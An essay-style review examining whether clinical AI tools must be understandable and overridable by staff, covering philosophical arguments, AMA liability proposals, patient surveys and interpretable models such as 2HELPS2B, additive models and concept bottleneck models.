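Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose treating understanding as a set of abilities that researchers can test. They cite psychological research in which people consistently overrated their understanding of everyday objects. Their six groups of abilities are recognising what an output means, assessing whether it is adequate, predicting outputs, intervening to change them, explaining them, and designing an AI system. In one experiment they describe, people had to work out a decision tree's output and identify which values to change to alter it.

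Hospital staff mainly need to predict how a changed input would affect the output, spot errors, and give patients a reason for the output. Suppose the vendor has published a ten-line score, and a 71-year-old patient has 6 points for high lactate, a fast heart rate and age. A nurse who can read the score can predict that the total will drop to 4, below the alert threshold, if the patient's heart rate falls to 100.

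The nurse may also be able to spot an error. Some laboratories report lactate in milligrams per decilitre and others in millimoles per litre, and a normal result of 18 in the first unit is about 2 in the second. If software designed for the second unit receives the number 18, it will add 3 points for a normal lactate level. A nurse who sees that lactate contributed to the alert, rather than only the words "high risk", knows which result to check. If the result is correct, the nurse can tell the patient that a blood test and a fast pulse suggest a possible infection.

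A person can have one of these abilities without the others. An engineer might be able to explain the calculation but miss the wrong unit for lack of medical knowledge. An experienced nurse might see that an alert is absurd without being able to predict the next one. Saying that staff "understand" a tool is therefore too vague unless we also say what they can do with it. *In Terms of Explainability* adopts the abilities approach but sets a low standard, because it requires only one of the relevant abilities for understanding. Speith and colleagues count recognising what an output means as one of these abilities, so a nurse who can read "high risk" would meet that standard.

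### One alert, three people

Suppose the 71-year-old is recovering from surgery when the alert appears, and the nurse has to decide quickly whether to call a doctor. In *Combining Human-centred Explainability and Explainable AI*, Koch and Fortes Rey distinguish between explaining how a system reached a result and explaining why the result is relevant to the user's current task. The nurse mostly needs the second, which here means knowing which findings caused the alert, how recent they are and what has changed since the last check. The tool's overall accuracy, such as the 30% of alerts that are right in the earlier example, is less useful because it doesn't help the nurse distinguish this alert from the others.

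Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues argue in *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) that doctors owe patients explanations because clinical decisions affect their health and must not be arbitrary, not because patients need to learn about the model. A patient who hears the explanation may also be able to correct it. For example, high doses of the asthma drug salbutamol can raise both heart rate and lactate, so a patient who hears that these findings set off the alert might mention having just used an inhaler many times.

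*Information That Matters* (2024) describes five questions that Lim and Dey expected users to ask about a system: what, why, why not, what if and how to. "Why not" is easy to overlook in a hospital. In the earlier example, the tool missed 10 of the 50 patients with sepsis. Those patients might well want to know why no alert appeared, but they can't find out from a tool that only explains its alerts.

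The hospital committee needs to know how the tool performed in tests on similar patients, how often its alerts are right on each ward, and how many more alerts there would be if the threshold were lowered from 6 points to 5. An explanation of this patient's alert is of little use to the committee. Transparency can provide much of the information it needs, even for the neural network. Good test results might therefore satisfy the committee even if the nurse can't understand the tool's individual alerts.

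### Control without understanding, and understanding without control

A nurse can dismiss a neural network's alert with one click while knowing nothing about how the network works. Conversely, a patient with an implanted defibrillator may know exactly which heart rate triggers a shock but have no way to stop the shock.

Understanding and control make each other more useful. A nurse who sees that an alert was caused by a lactate value in the wrong unit has a good reason to dismiss it, while a nurse who can't see the cause can also dismiss it but has to guess whether that's right. Finding the wrong unit is also more useful if somebody at the hospital can correct it in the software.

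Some patients worry about whether staff will understand an AI system but not about whether they can override it. *Is accuracy enough?* (Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 patients who had previously had neurophysiological examinations, such as tests of nerve function, at Oslo University Hospital. Half were concerned that staff would not understand well enough how an AI system worked, and 36% were concerned that staff could not override its errors. At least 14% therefore had the first concern without the second. Only 11% of invited patients took part, so the figures may not be typical of patients in general.

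## Arguments for requiring control and understanding, and the replies

Many patients and doctors want AI tools that staff can understand and override, but this doesn't settle whether a hospital should turn down a tool that lacks these qualities, especially if it is more accurate than the alternatives. Philosophers, lawyers and doctors have offered five main arguments for requiring control or understanding. Parts of these arguments support requiring proven reliability rather than control or understanding. Proven reliability means good evidence that a tool is right often enough on patients like the hospital's own. A tool can have it even if nobody can follow its calculation.

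### Acting on unexplained advice

The argument from justification is about what a clinician has good reason to believe.

1. Clinicians should act on advice only if they have good reason to think it is right.
2. Clinicians who can't follow how a tool reached its advice have no good reason to think it is right.
3. Nobody can follow how a black box reaches its advice.

Therefore, clinicians should not act on the advice of a black box.

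In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan identified three problems behind this worry, which Hatherley and colleagues summarise. The justification problem is the argument above. The antidiscrimination problem is that clinicians who can't follow a tool's reasoning can't detect whether bias or an irrelevant pattern has distorted its output. The reconciliation problem is that they have no rational way to resolve a disagreement with the tool. Krishnan regards interpretability as only a means of solving such problems. Other means may work as well, so Krishnan doesn't conclude that medical AI has to be interpretable.

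Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors can have good reason to use something without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers still disagree about how lithium steadies mood in bipolar disorder. Doctors had good reason to prescribe both because patients who took them got better. According to Rueda and colleagues, London adds that most standard clinical models also track associations rather than causes, and that demanding explanations could make some AI models less accurate. They also cite Scott Robbins, who accepts that explanations are sometimes useful but objects to requiring them everywhere.

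Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma turned this into a general theory in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). Under their "computational reliabilism", people are justified in believing an output if the process behind it usually gives correct results. Evidence that a process is reliable includes tests of the software against real data, stable results when conditions vary, a good record for similar methods, and the judgement of experts. People can check all of these without following the calculation. Durán and Jongsma add that a reliable result doesn't by itself justify a treatment, because the doctor still has to consider what is good for the patient.

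London's comparison with drugs is convincing about what kind of evidence counts, but less convincing about whether evidence from one hospital applies at another. A lithium tablet is chemically the same in every hospital, while a model's accuracy can depend on local equipment and record-keeping. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) describes a model from Mount Sinai hospital that was very good at picking out high-risk patients from their X-rays, but performed far worse at other hospitals. The model had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that Mount Sinai used for its intensive care patients, so its good results there gave doctors elsewhere no reason to trust it.

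Where good reliability figures exist, they go a long way towards solving the reconciliation problem. The sepsis alert in the earlier example had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so an alert is eight times as likely for a patient with sepsis as for one without it (0.80 / 0.10). By Bayes' theorem,

odds of sepsis after an alert = odds before it × sensitivity / (1 − specificity).

Doctors don't have to know how a sepsis alert works to adjust their estimates after it. Suppose a doctor has examined a patient and thinks the chance of sepsis is 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99. The alert should multiply those odds by 8, making them 8 to 99, or a chance of about 7%. A doctor who started at 30% should move to about 77%.

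But the calculation assumes that the alert is independent of what the doctor already knows. If the doctor's 30% estimate was based on a high lactate result that also triggered the alert, multiplying the odds by eight counts the lactate twice. The doctor therefore needs to know at least which findings the alert relied on. This requires only a limited understanding of the system, but overall accuracy figures can't provide it.

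Explaining one patient's score would seldom reveal discrimination. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* (Fenech and Buston, 2020) describes an algorithm that US health providers widely used to decide which patients should get extra services. Black patients had to be considerably sicker than white patients to receive the same score. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who reported the problem in 2019, found it by comparing many patients' scores with their health records. They traced it to the developer's decision to use predicted cost of care as a measure of need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. A doctor looking at one score would probably have missed this, but an auditor with thousands of patients' records could find it without understanding how the algorithm calculated the scores.

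The argument from justification therefore mostly supports requiring that tools be proven reliable, which hospitals should check locally and for different groups of patients. It supports requiring understanding only of what information the tool used.

### Catching errors

The argument from safety treats clinicians as a check on the machine.

1. Every clinical tool makes some errors that could harm patients.
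2. Clinicians who understand a tool's output and can override it will prevent more harm than they cause.
3. Hospitals should adopt any affordable safeguard that prevents more harm than it causes.

Therefore, hospitals should make sure that clinicians can understand and override their tools.

Amann and colleagues give good reasons to expect errors. Mistakes and noise in medical records cause random errors, and training data that don't represent the patients cause systematic ones. Amann and colleagues also compare AI tools with blood tests, where doctors know the chemical reactions involved but usually can't explain an individual result. An AI tool can often give some explanation of an individual prediction, and a doctor who sees that the tool relied on something odd can look again.

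The trouble is that clinicians who can overrule a tool's errors can also overrule its correct answers. Suppose a tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases. Clinicians correct a share *c* of its errors but also overturn a share *f* of its correct answers. Overriding reduces the total number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

If a tool is right in 900 cases out of 1,000, doctors who correct half of its errors gain 50 right answers. If they also overturn a tenth of its correct answers, they lose 90. The better the tool, the harder it is for them to improve on it. With a tool that is right in 980 cases, doctors who correct half of its errors have to leave about 99% of its correct answers alone to break even. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they aren't. If missing a case of sepsis is much worse than giving unnecessary antibiotics, it may be worth overturning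 several correct answers to prevent one missed case.

A tool's advantage can be lost when people are free to disagree with it, as happened in an experiment with emergency calls in Copenhagen. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes software that transcribes calls as they happen and alerts the dispatcher, without explanation, if the patient seems to be in cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers had, and did so faster, although a larger share of its alarms were false. Researchers then ran a randomised trial in which dispatchers received the alerts during live calls and could follow or ignore them. The software again recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers, but those who received its alerts seem to have largely ignored them, and did not recognise significantly more cardiac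 arrests than those working without them.

One reply is that the dispatchers would have trusted the alerts if they had understood them. Hildt considers this plausible and reports that Amann and colleagues suggested it in an analysis of the case. But the trial didn't compare explained alerts with unexplained ones, so it can't show whether explanations would have increased trust. Hildt also points out that nobody has studied why the dispatchers ignored the alerts, and that poor training or the number of false alarms could be the reason. Other experiments have had mixed results on whether explanations help clinicians tell right outputs from wrong ones.

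The safety argument is stronger for developers and hospitals, who have more time to find and fix faults. Amann and colleagues recommend that developers use explanation methods to find faults like the one in the Mount Sinai model before clinical testing. Tests at other hospitals can also expose such a fault, but they don't reveal its cause, which developers need to know to fix it. A hospital that can switch off a faulty tool or have it changed can prevent harm without relying on a dispatcher to spot each error during a call. Safety is therefore a good reason to give developers understanding and hospitals control. Whether it also justifies giving clinicians a veto over each output depends on how good the tool is and how well they judge when to overrule it.

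### Answering for harm

Doctors have an obvious interest in the argument from responsibility.

1. People should answer for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and prevented it.
2. Clinicians can foresee and prevent the harm an AI tool causes only if they understand and control the tool.
3. Clinicians should answer for the harm caused by the AI tools they use.

Therefore, clinicians should understand and control the AI tools they use.

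In reply, the AMA rejects the assumption that clinicians should answer for all such harm. On 29 October 2026, it published a framework on liability for clinical AI (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The framework gives separate duties to physicians, AI developers and the healthcare organisations that deploy the tools. The AMA reasons that physicians do not control much of the development and deployment of AI, so nobody should expect them to be the safeguard against harm to patients (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The framework also targets indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*), in which one party to a contract agrees to cover the other's losses. A vendor could use such a clause to pass the cost of a lawsuit to a hospital or medical practice.

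Two weeks later, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient, Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If an organisation requires its doctors to use a particular product and it makes a harmful error, the AMA would hold the organisation or the vendor responsible. In one of its examples, a system bases a plausible treatment recommendation on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may have no way to check what information the system used.

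Contracts can currently have the opposite effect. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A right to override can therefore move the blame to doctors even when they lack the time or information to use it, as with the hurried radiologist described earlier. Medical Economics (2025) quotes an expert who believes physicians still "bear the biggest risk", and notes that hospitals are exposed to liability if they fail to validate tools, train staff and audit results.

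The AMA represents the doctors its proposal would protect, and the other parties also favour rules that suit them. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring AI systems, while AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Legal protection could also give doctors less reason to check an AI system's output. The AMA's framework partly answers this objection by leaving doctors with some duties.

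It is harder to assign responsibility for an error that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. An engineer may know that a neural network is wrong in 2% of cases without knowing which ones. If people must answer only for what they could foresee, an injured patient might have no one to hold responsible. Such patients may also struggle to prove that an opaque algorithm caused their injury. Fenech and Buston discuss a legal approach that would help them, in which courts presume that the manufacturer was at fault unless it proves otherwise, as they have done in some cases of harm from machinery. This separates compensation from blame. A company that profits from a tool might fairly pay for the injuries the tool causes even if none of its engineers did anything wrong.

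Fenech and Buston also report a proposal from the Canadian Association of Radiologists to make liability depend on how autonomous the tool is. A clinician would usually be liable for a misdiagnosis made with a tool that only assists. The more a tool does by itself, the more liability would shift to the manufacturer, provided the clinician used it as intended.

Responsibility is thus a strong argument for matching liability to control, which a legislature can do by changing who is liable or who has control. It also supports requiring understanding, because doctors should know when a tool is likely to fail, but they can learn this from test results and a list of known limitations. In Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, one panellist considered physicians ultimately responsible for patient outcomes and therefore wanted developers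 to be transparent about what their tools can and can't do.

### Reasons and values in the patient's choice

The argument from autonomy is about the patient's decision.

1. Patients are entitled to choose their treatment in the light of their own values.
2. They can do this only if they can learn the reasons for a recommendation and if their values can change it.
3. A black box that ranks treatments by a fixed goal gives no reasons and takes no account of the patient's values.

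Therefore, doctors should not base treatment recommendations on such a tool.

Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021) that if AI systems become more accurate than doctors, doctors will have an obligation to rely on them. Doctors would then pass on recommendations without being able to discuss the reasons for them with their patients. On this argument, greater accuracy makes the problem worse, because doctors would find it harder to justify departing from a more accurate tool.

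Rosalind McDougall is more concerned with values. *Computer knows best?* (2019) discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked treatments for cancer patients. Any ranking depends on a judgement about what matters, such as whether a longer life is worth more suffering. If the software makes that judgement, McDougall argues, medicine risks replacing "doctor knows best" with "computer knows best". McDougall proposes "value-flexible" design, in which the patient's priorities shape the ranking.

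Suppose that patients live an average of 24 months on one treatment, with severe nausea for much of that time, and 20 months on another, with few side effects. A tool designed to maximise survival would rank the first treatment higher. But two patients with the same scans and blood tests could reasonably choose differently. A value-flexible tool would record how the patient weighs time against comfort before ranking the treatments.

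One objection is that, in ordinary practice, patients have never needed to know how a medical technology works to consent to it. Amann and colleagues compare AI with magnetic resonance imaging, where a patient should hear about the core principles and the risks but not every detail. They think opaque software makes even this difficult. Still, the minimum they ask for is fairly undemanding: what the system takes in, what it does, what it produces, and how it learned from examples. A doctor with some training could explain that much about a neural network in a few minutes.

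But choosing between treatments is more complicated than consenting to a scan, and the patient needs more than a description of the software to do it. Hildt argues that people who receive a black box's output without knowing how the system produced it can only decide whether to rely on it. An AMA trustee similarly said in the association's *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* that doctors need tools they can discuss with patients when they make decisions together.

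The example of the two treatments suggests that a doctor and patient can discuss much of the decision without knowing how the model works. The patient needs to know the likely survival and side effects of each option, and how certain the estimates are. An opaque model could supply all of this information and leave the ranking to the patient and doctor. It couldn't show why its estimate for this patient was 24 months when the usual figure was, say, 15. A patient might well ask, and the doctor could only cite the model's past accuracy. Bjerring has since argued, in the paper with Hatherley and Munch, that approximate explanations can help doctors talk to patients about such outputs, so the conflict may be less severe than it appeared in 2021.

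McDougall's argument therefore supports control, in particular the patient's power to set the goal. Bjerring and Busch's argument supports understanding, but mostly of the medical reasons for a choice and only sometimes of the model's calculation.

### Challenging a decision

Patients may want to dispute a hospital's decision even when they have no choice to make themselves. The argument from contestability is based on this. Contestability is the ability of an affected person to challenge an output and have it reconsidered.

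1. People are entitled to challenge decisions that seriously affect their health.
2. They can do so only if they can find out the grounds for the decision.
3. When a decision depends on a black box, nobody can tell them the grounds.

Therefore, hospitals should not let such decisions depend on black boxes.

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020) that patients should be able to contest an AI diagnostic system's use of their data, its possible biases, its performance, and the division of labour between the system and clinicians. A patient might point out that their record contained an old diagnosis, that nobody had tested the tool on people over 80, or that no doctor had looked at the scan.

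To answer any of these challenges, the hospital needs its own records and some facts from the vendor, but nobody has to read a neural network's weights. The hospital can therefore often give useful grounds for a decision even when the calculation is opaque. Ploug and Holm's account in this respect supports transparency. It also supports control, because a challenge can't change a decision unless somebody has the authority to reconsider it.

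Rueda and colleagues think that more than accuracy is necessary when hospitals allocate scarce care, such as organs or intensive care beds. They distinguish outcome-oriented justice, which judges an allocation by results such as the number of lives saved, from procedural justice, which judges how the decision was made. Accuracy matters most for outcome-oriented justice. They argue that procedural justice requires accountability, the avoidance of bias, and transparency, and that an unexplained algorithm undermines all three. Their main example is the allocation of livers for transplant, where a liver given to one patient is unavailable to another.

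One reply is that requiring explanations could lead to more deaths. An opaque model might choose 100 liver recipients of whom 88 survive the first year, while a readable model's choices lead to 85 survivors. Requiring the readable model would then mean three more deaths, which the families may also consider unfair. Rueda and colleagues acknowledge the value of accuracy, but respond that a just allocation should be judged by its "comprehensive outcomes", which include both ideas of justice. They also doubt that explainability always requires sacrificing accuracy, since some recent medical models have been both accurate and explainable. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further, arguing that hospitals should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

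Since 2002, the United States has ranked most adults waiting for a liver transplant by a readable formula called MELD, which estimates their risk of death from a few blood tests. One of these measures creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up when the kidneys fail. Women tend to have less muscle, so the score underestimated how ill many of them were, and they were more likely than men to die waiting. Death statistics revealed the disadvantage, but because the formula was public, critics could also identify the creatinine term as one of the causes. A revised version adopted in 2023 gives women extra points.

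This is good evidence that a public formula helps people challenge a policy, but weaker evidence that individual patients need one, because researchers did the work, not patients. Still, Rueda and colleagues' argument for requiring understanding is stronger than most of the others. A patient whose liver goes to someone else can't simply seek a second opinion or choose a different treatment, so a reason may be all the hospital can offer.

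### Do doctors explain themselves any better?

Critics of these arguments often accuse their opponents of a double standard, because doctors make opaque decisions too. Fenech and Buston call the human brain a black box, and note that people readily rationalise their decisions afterwards and that medicine has worked with such decision-makers for millennia. Hatherley and colleagues use the comparison to defend explanations that only approximate what a model did. They argue that human experts' explanations also often don't match the process behind their judgements, and can be biased or encourage overconfidence, yet doctors and patients rely on them.

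Fenech and Buston themselves reply that a patient can have a conversation with a doctor. The patient can ask whether the doctor considered their kidney disease, or what would change the recommendation. The doctor's replies commit them to reasons that a colleague can check against the evidence, even if the answers don't describe what happened in the doctor's brain. A doctor who can't defend a recommendation may also withdraw it. A patient can't question a bare risk score in this way. Language models can now hold such conversations too, but a fluent answer doesn't prove that the model relied on the reasons it gives.

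Another difference is scale. A doctor's mistaken habit harms that doctor's patients, and colleagues trained elsewhere may notice it, but a model can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that buys the software.

The charge of a double standard works best against people who would reject any tool that can't fully explain its decisions, since no doctor could pass that test. It doesn't show that opaque tools need no safeguards, because doctors themselves need years of supervised training, examinations and a licence, and patients can get a second opinion. The AMA has applied similar thinking to AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* that the AMA's governance framework for these agents covers licensure as well as liability. If doctors and machines are to face the same standard, the most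 natural one is to require proven reliability and someone who can answer questions about the decision.

### What two citizens' juries chose

Two citizens' juries in the United Kingdom have also weighed accuracy against explanation, as Sabine van der Veer and colleagues report in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people, chosen to reflect the wider population, who hear evidence and discuss a policy question before they vote. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days.

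The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys with patients, screening job applicants, and selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme. For each use, they voted on three systems, of which the more accurate were less explainable.

The jurors favoured accuracy over explanation in the medical cases, but valued explanation at least as much as accuracy in the other two. Those who preferred accuracy mentioned the effects of decisions on people's lives and the potential for more efficient services. Those who preferred explanations said that people could learn from them and do better next time, and that bias would be easier to find and correct. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to improve the next application, whereas someone having a stroke mainly needs the right diagnosis quickly.

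The kidney result is awkward for Rueda and colleagues' argument, because kidneys are as clear a case of scarce care as livers. A majority can be wrong about fairness, and the jurors weren't patients who had just been passed over for a kidney. But the vote is evidence against the claim that the public would find an unexplained allocation unacceptable.

The study had only 36 jurors, so it can't estimate public opinion precisely. The jurors could also take each system's accuracy as given. A hospital usually can't, because its evidence may be a vendor's figure from other hospitals, and such a figure would have made the Mount Sinai model look excellent. The votes are therefore best read as support for systems whose accuracy has been established rather than just advertised by a vendor.

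Public support for medical AI also depends on the task. Fenech and Buston commissioned a survey, with a sample chosen to represent UK adults, in which 45% agreed that AI should help diagnose disease. Only 17% thought it should take on other tasks of doctors and nurses, such as breaking bad news, and 63% said it should not. The Oslo patients who worried about staff not understanding AI systems may not disagree with the British jurors, because the Oslo survey asked patients about their concerns, while the jurors had to decide how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation.

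## Models simple enough to read

Clinicians can read some models directly, and researchers can measure how much accuracy, if any, those models lose. Hospitals therefore don't always face the choice between accuracy and explanation that the British jurors were given.

### A points score learned from data

Experts wrote most of medicine's hundreds of points scores by hand, but a computer can also learn one from data. One such learned score, 2HELPS2B, estimates the risk that a hospital patient will have a seizure while an electroencephalogram (EEG) records the electrical activity of their brain. Some seizures show up only on the recording, but long recordings are expensive, so staff need to know who should have one. Struck, Ustun and colleagues built the score from 5,427 recordings at three US hospitals (*Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized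 Patients*, 2017).

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief bursts of rhythmic activity that may be seizures | 2 |
| Certain repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or on both sides independently | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of those patterns | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| A past seizure, or a suspected recent one | 1 |

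Suppose a patient with a head injury may have had a seizure in the ambulance (1 point). The EEG shows a repeating discharge on one side of the brain (1 point) at 2.5 per second (1 point), and none of the other findings. The total is 3, and the published table gives the risk for that score.

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
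| Patients who had seizures in a later test | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

This patient's predicted risk is 50%. If the discharge had repeated only once per second, the score would have been 2 and the risk 27%. In *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020) ran the later test on 2,111 new patients at six hospitals. They found that only about 3% of patients who scored 0 in the first hour had a seizure within 72 hours, so an hour of recording was enough for those patients. They recommend at least 24 hours of recording for patients who score 2 or more.

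The predicted risk of a seizure is 1 / (1 + *e*^(3 − score)), so each extra point multiplies the predicted odds by *e*, or about 2.7.

The program that learned the score, RiskSLIM, searches for the points that best fit the data, within limits that the researchers choose. Here it could use at most six findings, each worth a whole number from −10 to 10. Even for one set of six findings, that allows about 86 million combinations. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes the general aim of such programs as minimising

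share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model.

With λ at 0.01, the program adds another term only if doing so cuts errors by at least one percentage point.

The simple score performed slightly worse than a regression that used 21 variables and fractional weights, with an area under the curve of 0.819 compared with 0.837. The score is easy to read partly because a specialist has already done the hardest work, recognising the patterns in the EEG.

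### From points to curves

A points score treats every patient above a cut-off alike. A generalised additive model replaces the points with curves:

*g*(E[*y*]) = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ).

Each *x* is a fact about the patient, such as age or temperature, and its curve *f* shows how much that fact raises or lowers the risk. The constant *b* sets the baseline. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, E[*y*] is the probability *p* of that outcome, and *g* converts it to log odds, the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). The model can then add up contributions without producing a probability below 0 or above 1.

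*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes a newer method called the explainable boosting machine. It fits a very small decision tree to the outcome using one feature, such as age, and adds a small fraction of the result to the age curve. It then does the same for the next feature, using the remaining error, and repeats the cycle through all the features many times. Each tree splits a feature into ranges, so the finished curve looks like a staircase, whereas older methods usually drew smooth curves. To make a prediction, the software looks up one number per feature and adds them. The model can also include selected pairs of features, which the software displays as heat maps.

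In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues show how to read such a model, using one that predicts death from pneumonia. They shift each curve so that its average contribution is zero. Values above zero then raise the risk, and values below lower it. About 10% of the patients died, a baseline of −2.2 in log odds. Being 86 adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If everything else contributes zero, the total is −0.85, or a 30% chance of death. For a 40-year-old with the same fever, age contributes −0.27 instead, which lowers the chance to 19%.

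The curves can also expose odd features of the data. The heart rate curve was high at both ends and flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, a range in which the data had no patients. Whoever compiled the records had apparently entered every normal heart rate as 0.

### Why asthma appeared to protect patients

In the mid-1990s, a large US project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one set of patients, they had an area under the curve of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each feature a single weight.

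The project also tried a program that learned readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule was true of the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have denied these patients the care that lowered their risk.

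The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as removing asthma from the data and retraining. But they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more aggressive care, which would have made them look safe to send home. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

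Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on 14,199 of the project's patients, using 46 features per patient. The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. A clinician can set that graph to zero to remove the effect, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without altering the other graphs. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. Nobody in the original project had noticed this.

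This is the clearest case of understanding giving people control, and it counts against the view that proven reliability is enough. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed the asthma rule, because the asthma patients there had also gone to intensive care. Removing the rule might even have slightly lowered the model's measured accuracy. A trial in which the model decided whom to admit could have revealed the error, but only by putting asthma patients at risk. A doctor who could read the model could find the error before the model was used on patients.

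However, the repair may not remove the whole effect, since other features, such as wheezing, may also identify many of the asthma patients. The correct value is also unclear, because the records contain little information about asthma patients who didn't get rapid treatment. Caruana and colleagues warn that, as in the earlier flu example, some curves would change if developers retrained the model with different features.

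### Editing a model by hand

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, a program that lets people edit these curves on a screen without programming. A physician on the team used it on a model that predicted which children should receive sepsis treatment, based on 26,564 patients. The temperature curve had a small dip in risk between 103 and 104°F (about 39.4 to 40°C). The team suspected that doctors had waited to see whether fever medicine worked before treating these children. The physician flattened the dip, worried that a child could die because their temperature fell within it.

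Some of the edits reflected value judgements. The physician raised the predicted risk for children with very low blood pressure readings, even though many of those readings were probably errors, because a false alarm seemed better than a missed case of sepsis. Wang and colleagues say they would edit a prostate cancer model differently, because false alarms do more harm there. Editing therefore lets people influence a model's goal as well as correct its mistakes.

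Edits can also have side effects. The pneumonia model gave patients over 100 a much lower risk than slightly younger ones, so the team raised the older patients' risk to match. GAM Changer showed that this edit affected 28 patients, disproportionately women, produced two new false alarms among them, and reduced overall accuracy by 0.0004. The program records every edit and can undo it, but it can't stop someone from drawing a curve that suits them. One of the seven data scientists who tried the program raised this worry.

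Deleting a term from a model doesn't always remove its influence. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) used survey answers from 442,067 US adults to identify people who had had a heart attack. With one threshold for both sexes, its additive model found 89.0% of the men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of the women's. Deleting every term that involved sex still left a gap of about 4 percentage points, because other answers carried much of the same information. Adding a separate baseline for each sex reduced the gap to about 1 point, but so did setting a separate threshold for each sex, which a hospital could also do with a black box. In this case, the readable model was more useful for finding the source of the gap than for closing it.

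### Readable steps for images

Additive models need inputs that are meaningful individually. A patient's age is meaningful by itself, but a single pixel in an X-ray isn't, because the diagnosis depends on how thousands of pixels combine. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on data dominated by such complex interactions. For images, researchers have instead tried to make the last steps of a neural network readable.

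A concept bottleneck model predicts named findings, such as bone spurs, before it predicts a diagnosis. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes the model's two components. The concept encoder is a neural network that estimates the probability of each finding on a list. The label predictor uses these probabilities to predict the diagnosis. To train the model, developers usually need images for which experts have recorded both the diagnosis and the findings.

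Suppose the label predictor calculates the log odds of knee arthritis as −2, plus 3 times the probability of bone spurs, plus 2 times the probability of a narrowed joint. The encoder gives these findings probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, so the log odds are 0.1, or a 52% chance of arthritis. A radiologist who can see bone spurs on the X-ray corrects their probability to 1, and the software recalculates the log odds as 2.8, or a 94% chance.

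The known fault of these models is leakage, in which the estimated value of a finding carries more information about the diagnosis than its true value does. If developers train the two components together, the encoder may output 0.91 for bone spurs in some images and 0.88 in others for reasons unrelated to spurs, and the label predictor can use the difference to guess the diagnosis. The radiologist then sees only part of the basis for the diagnosis. Correcting a value can also have unexpected effects, because replacing 0.91 with 1 erases the hidden information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) warns that leaky models may be unsafe in clinical use.

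*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round every finding to yes or no before the label predictor uses it. But Espinosa Zarlenga points out that a list of findings seldom covers everything relevant to a diagnosis, so blocking all leakage can make the model much less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is harmless if developers train the model to predict well when a person supplies the true findings. That is a reasonable argument that the radiologist would keep control, since corrections would still work. It is a weaker argument that the radiologist would understand the diagnosis, because the listed findings still wouldn't fully account for it.

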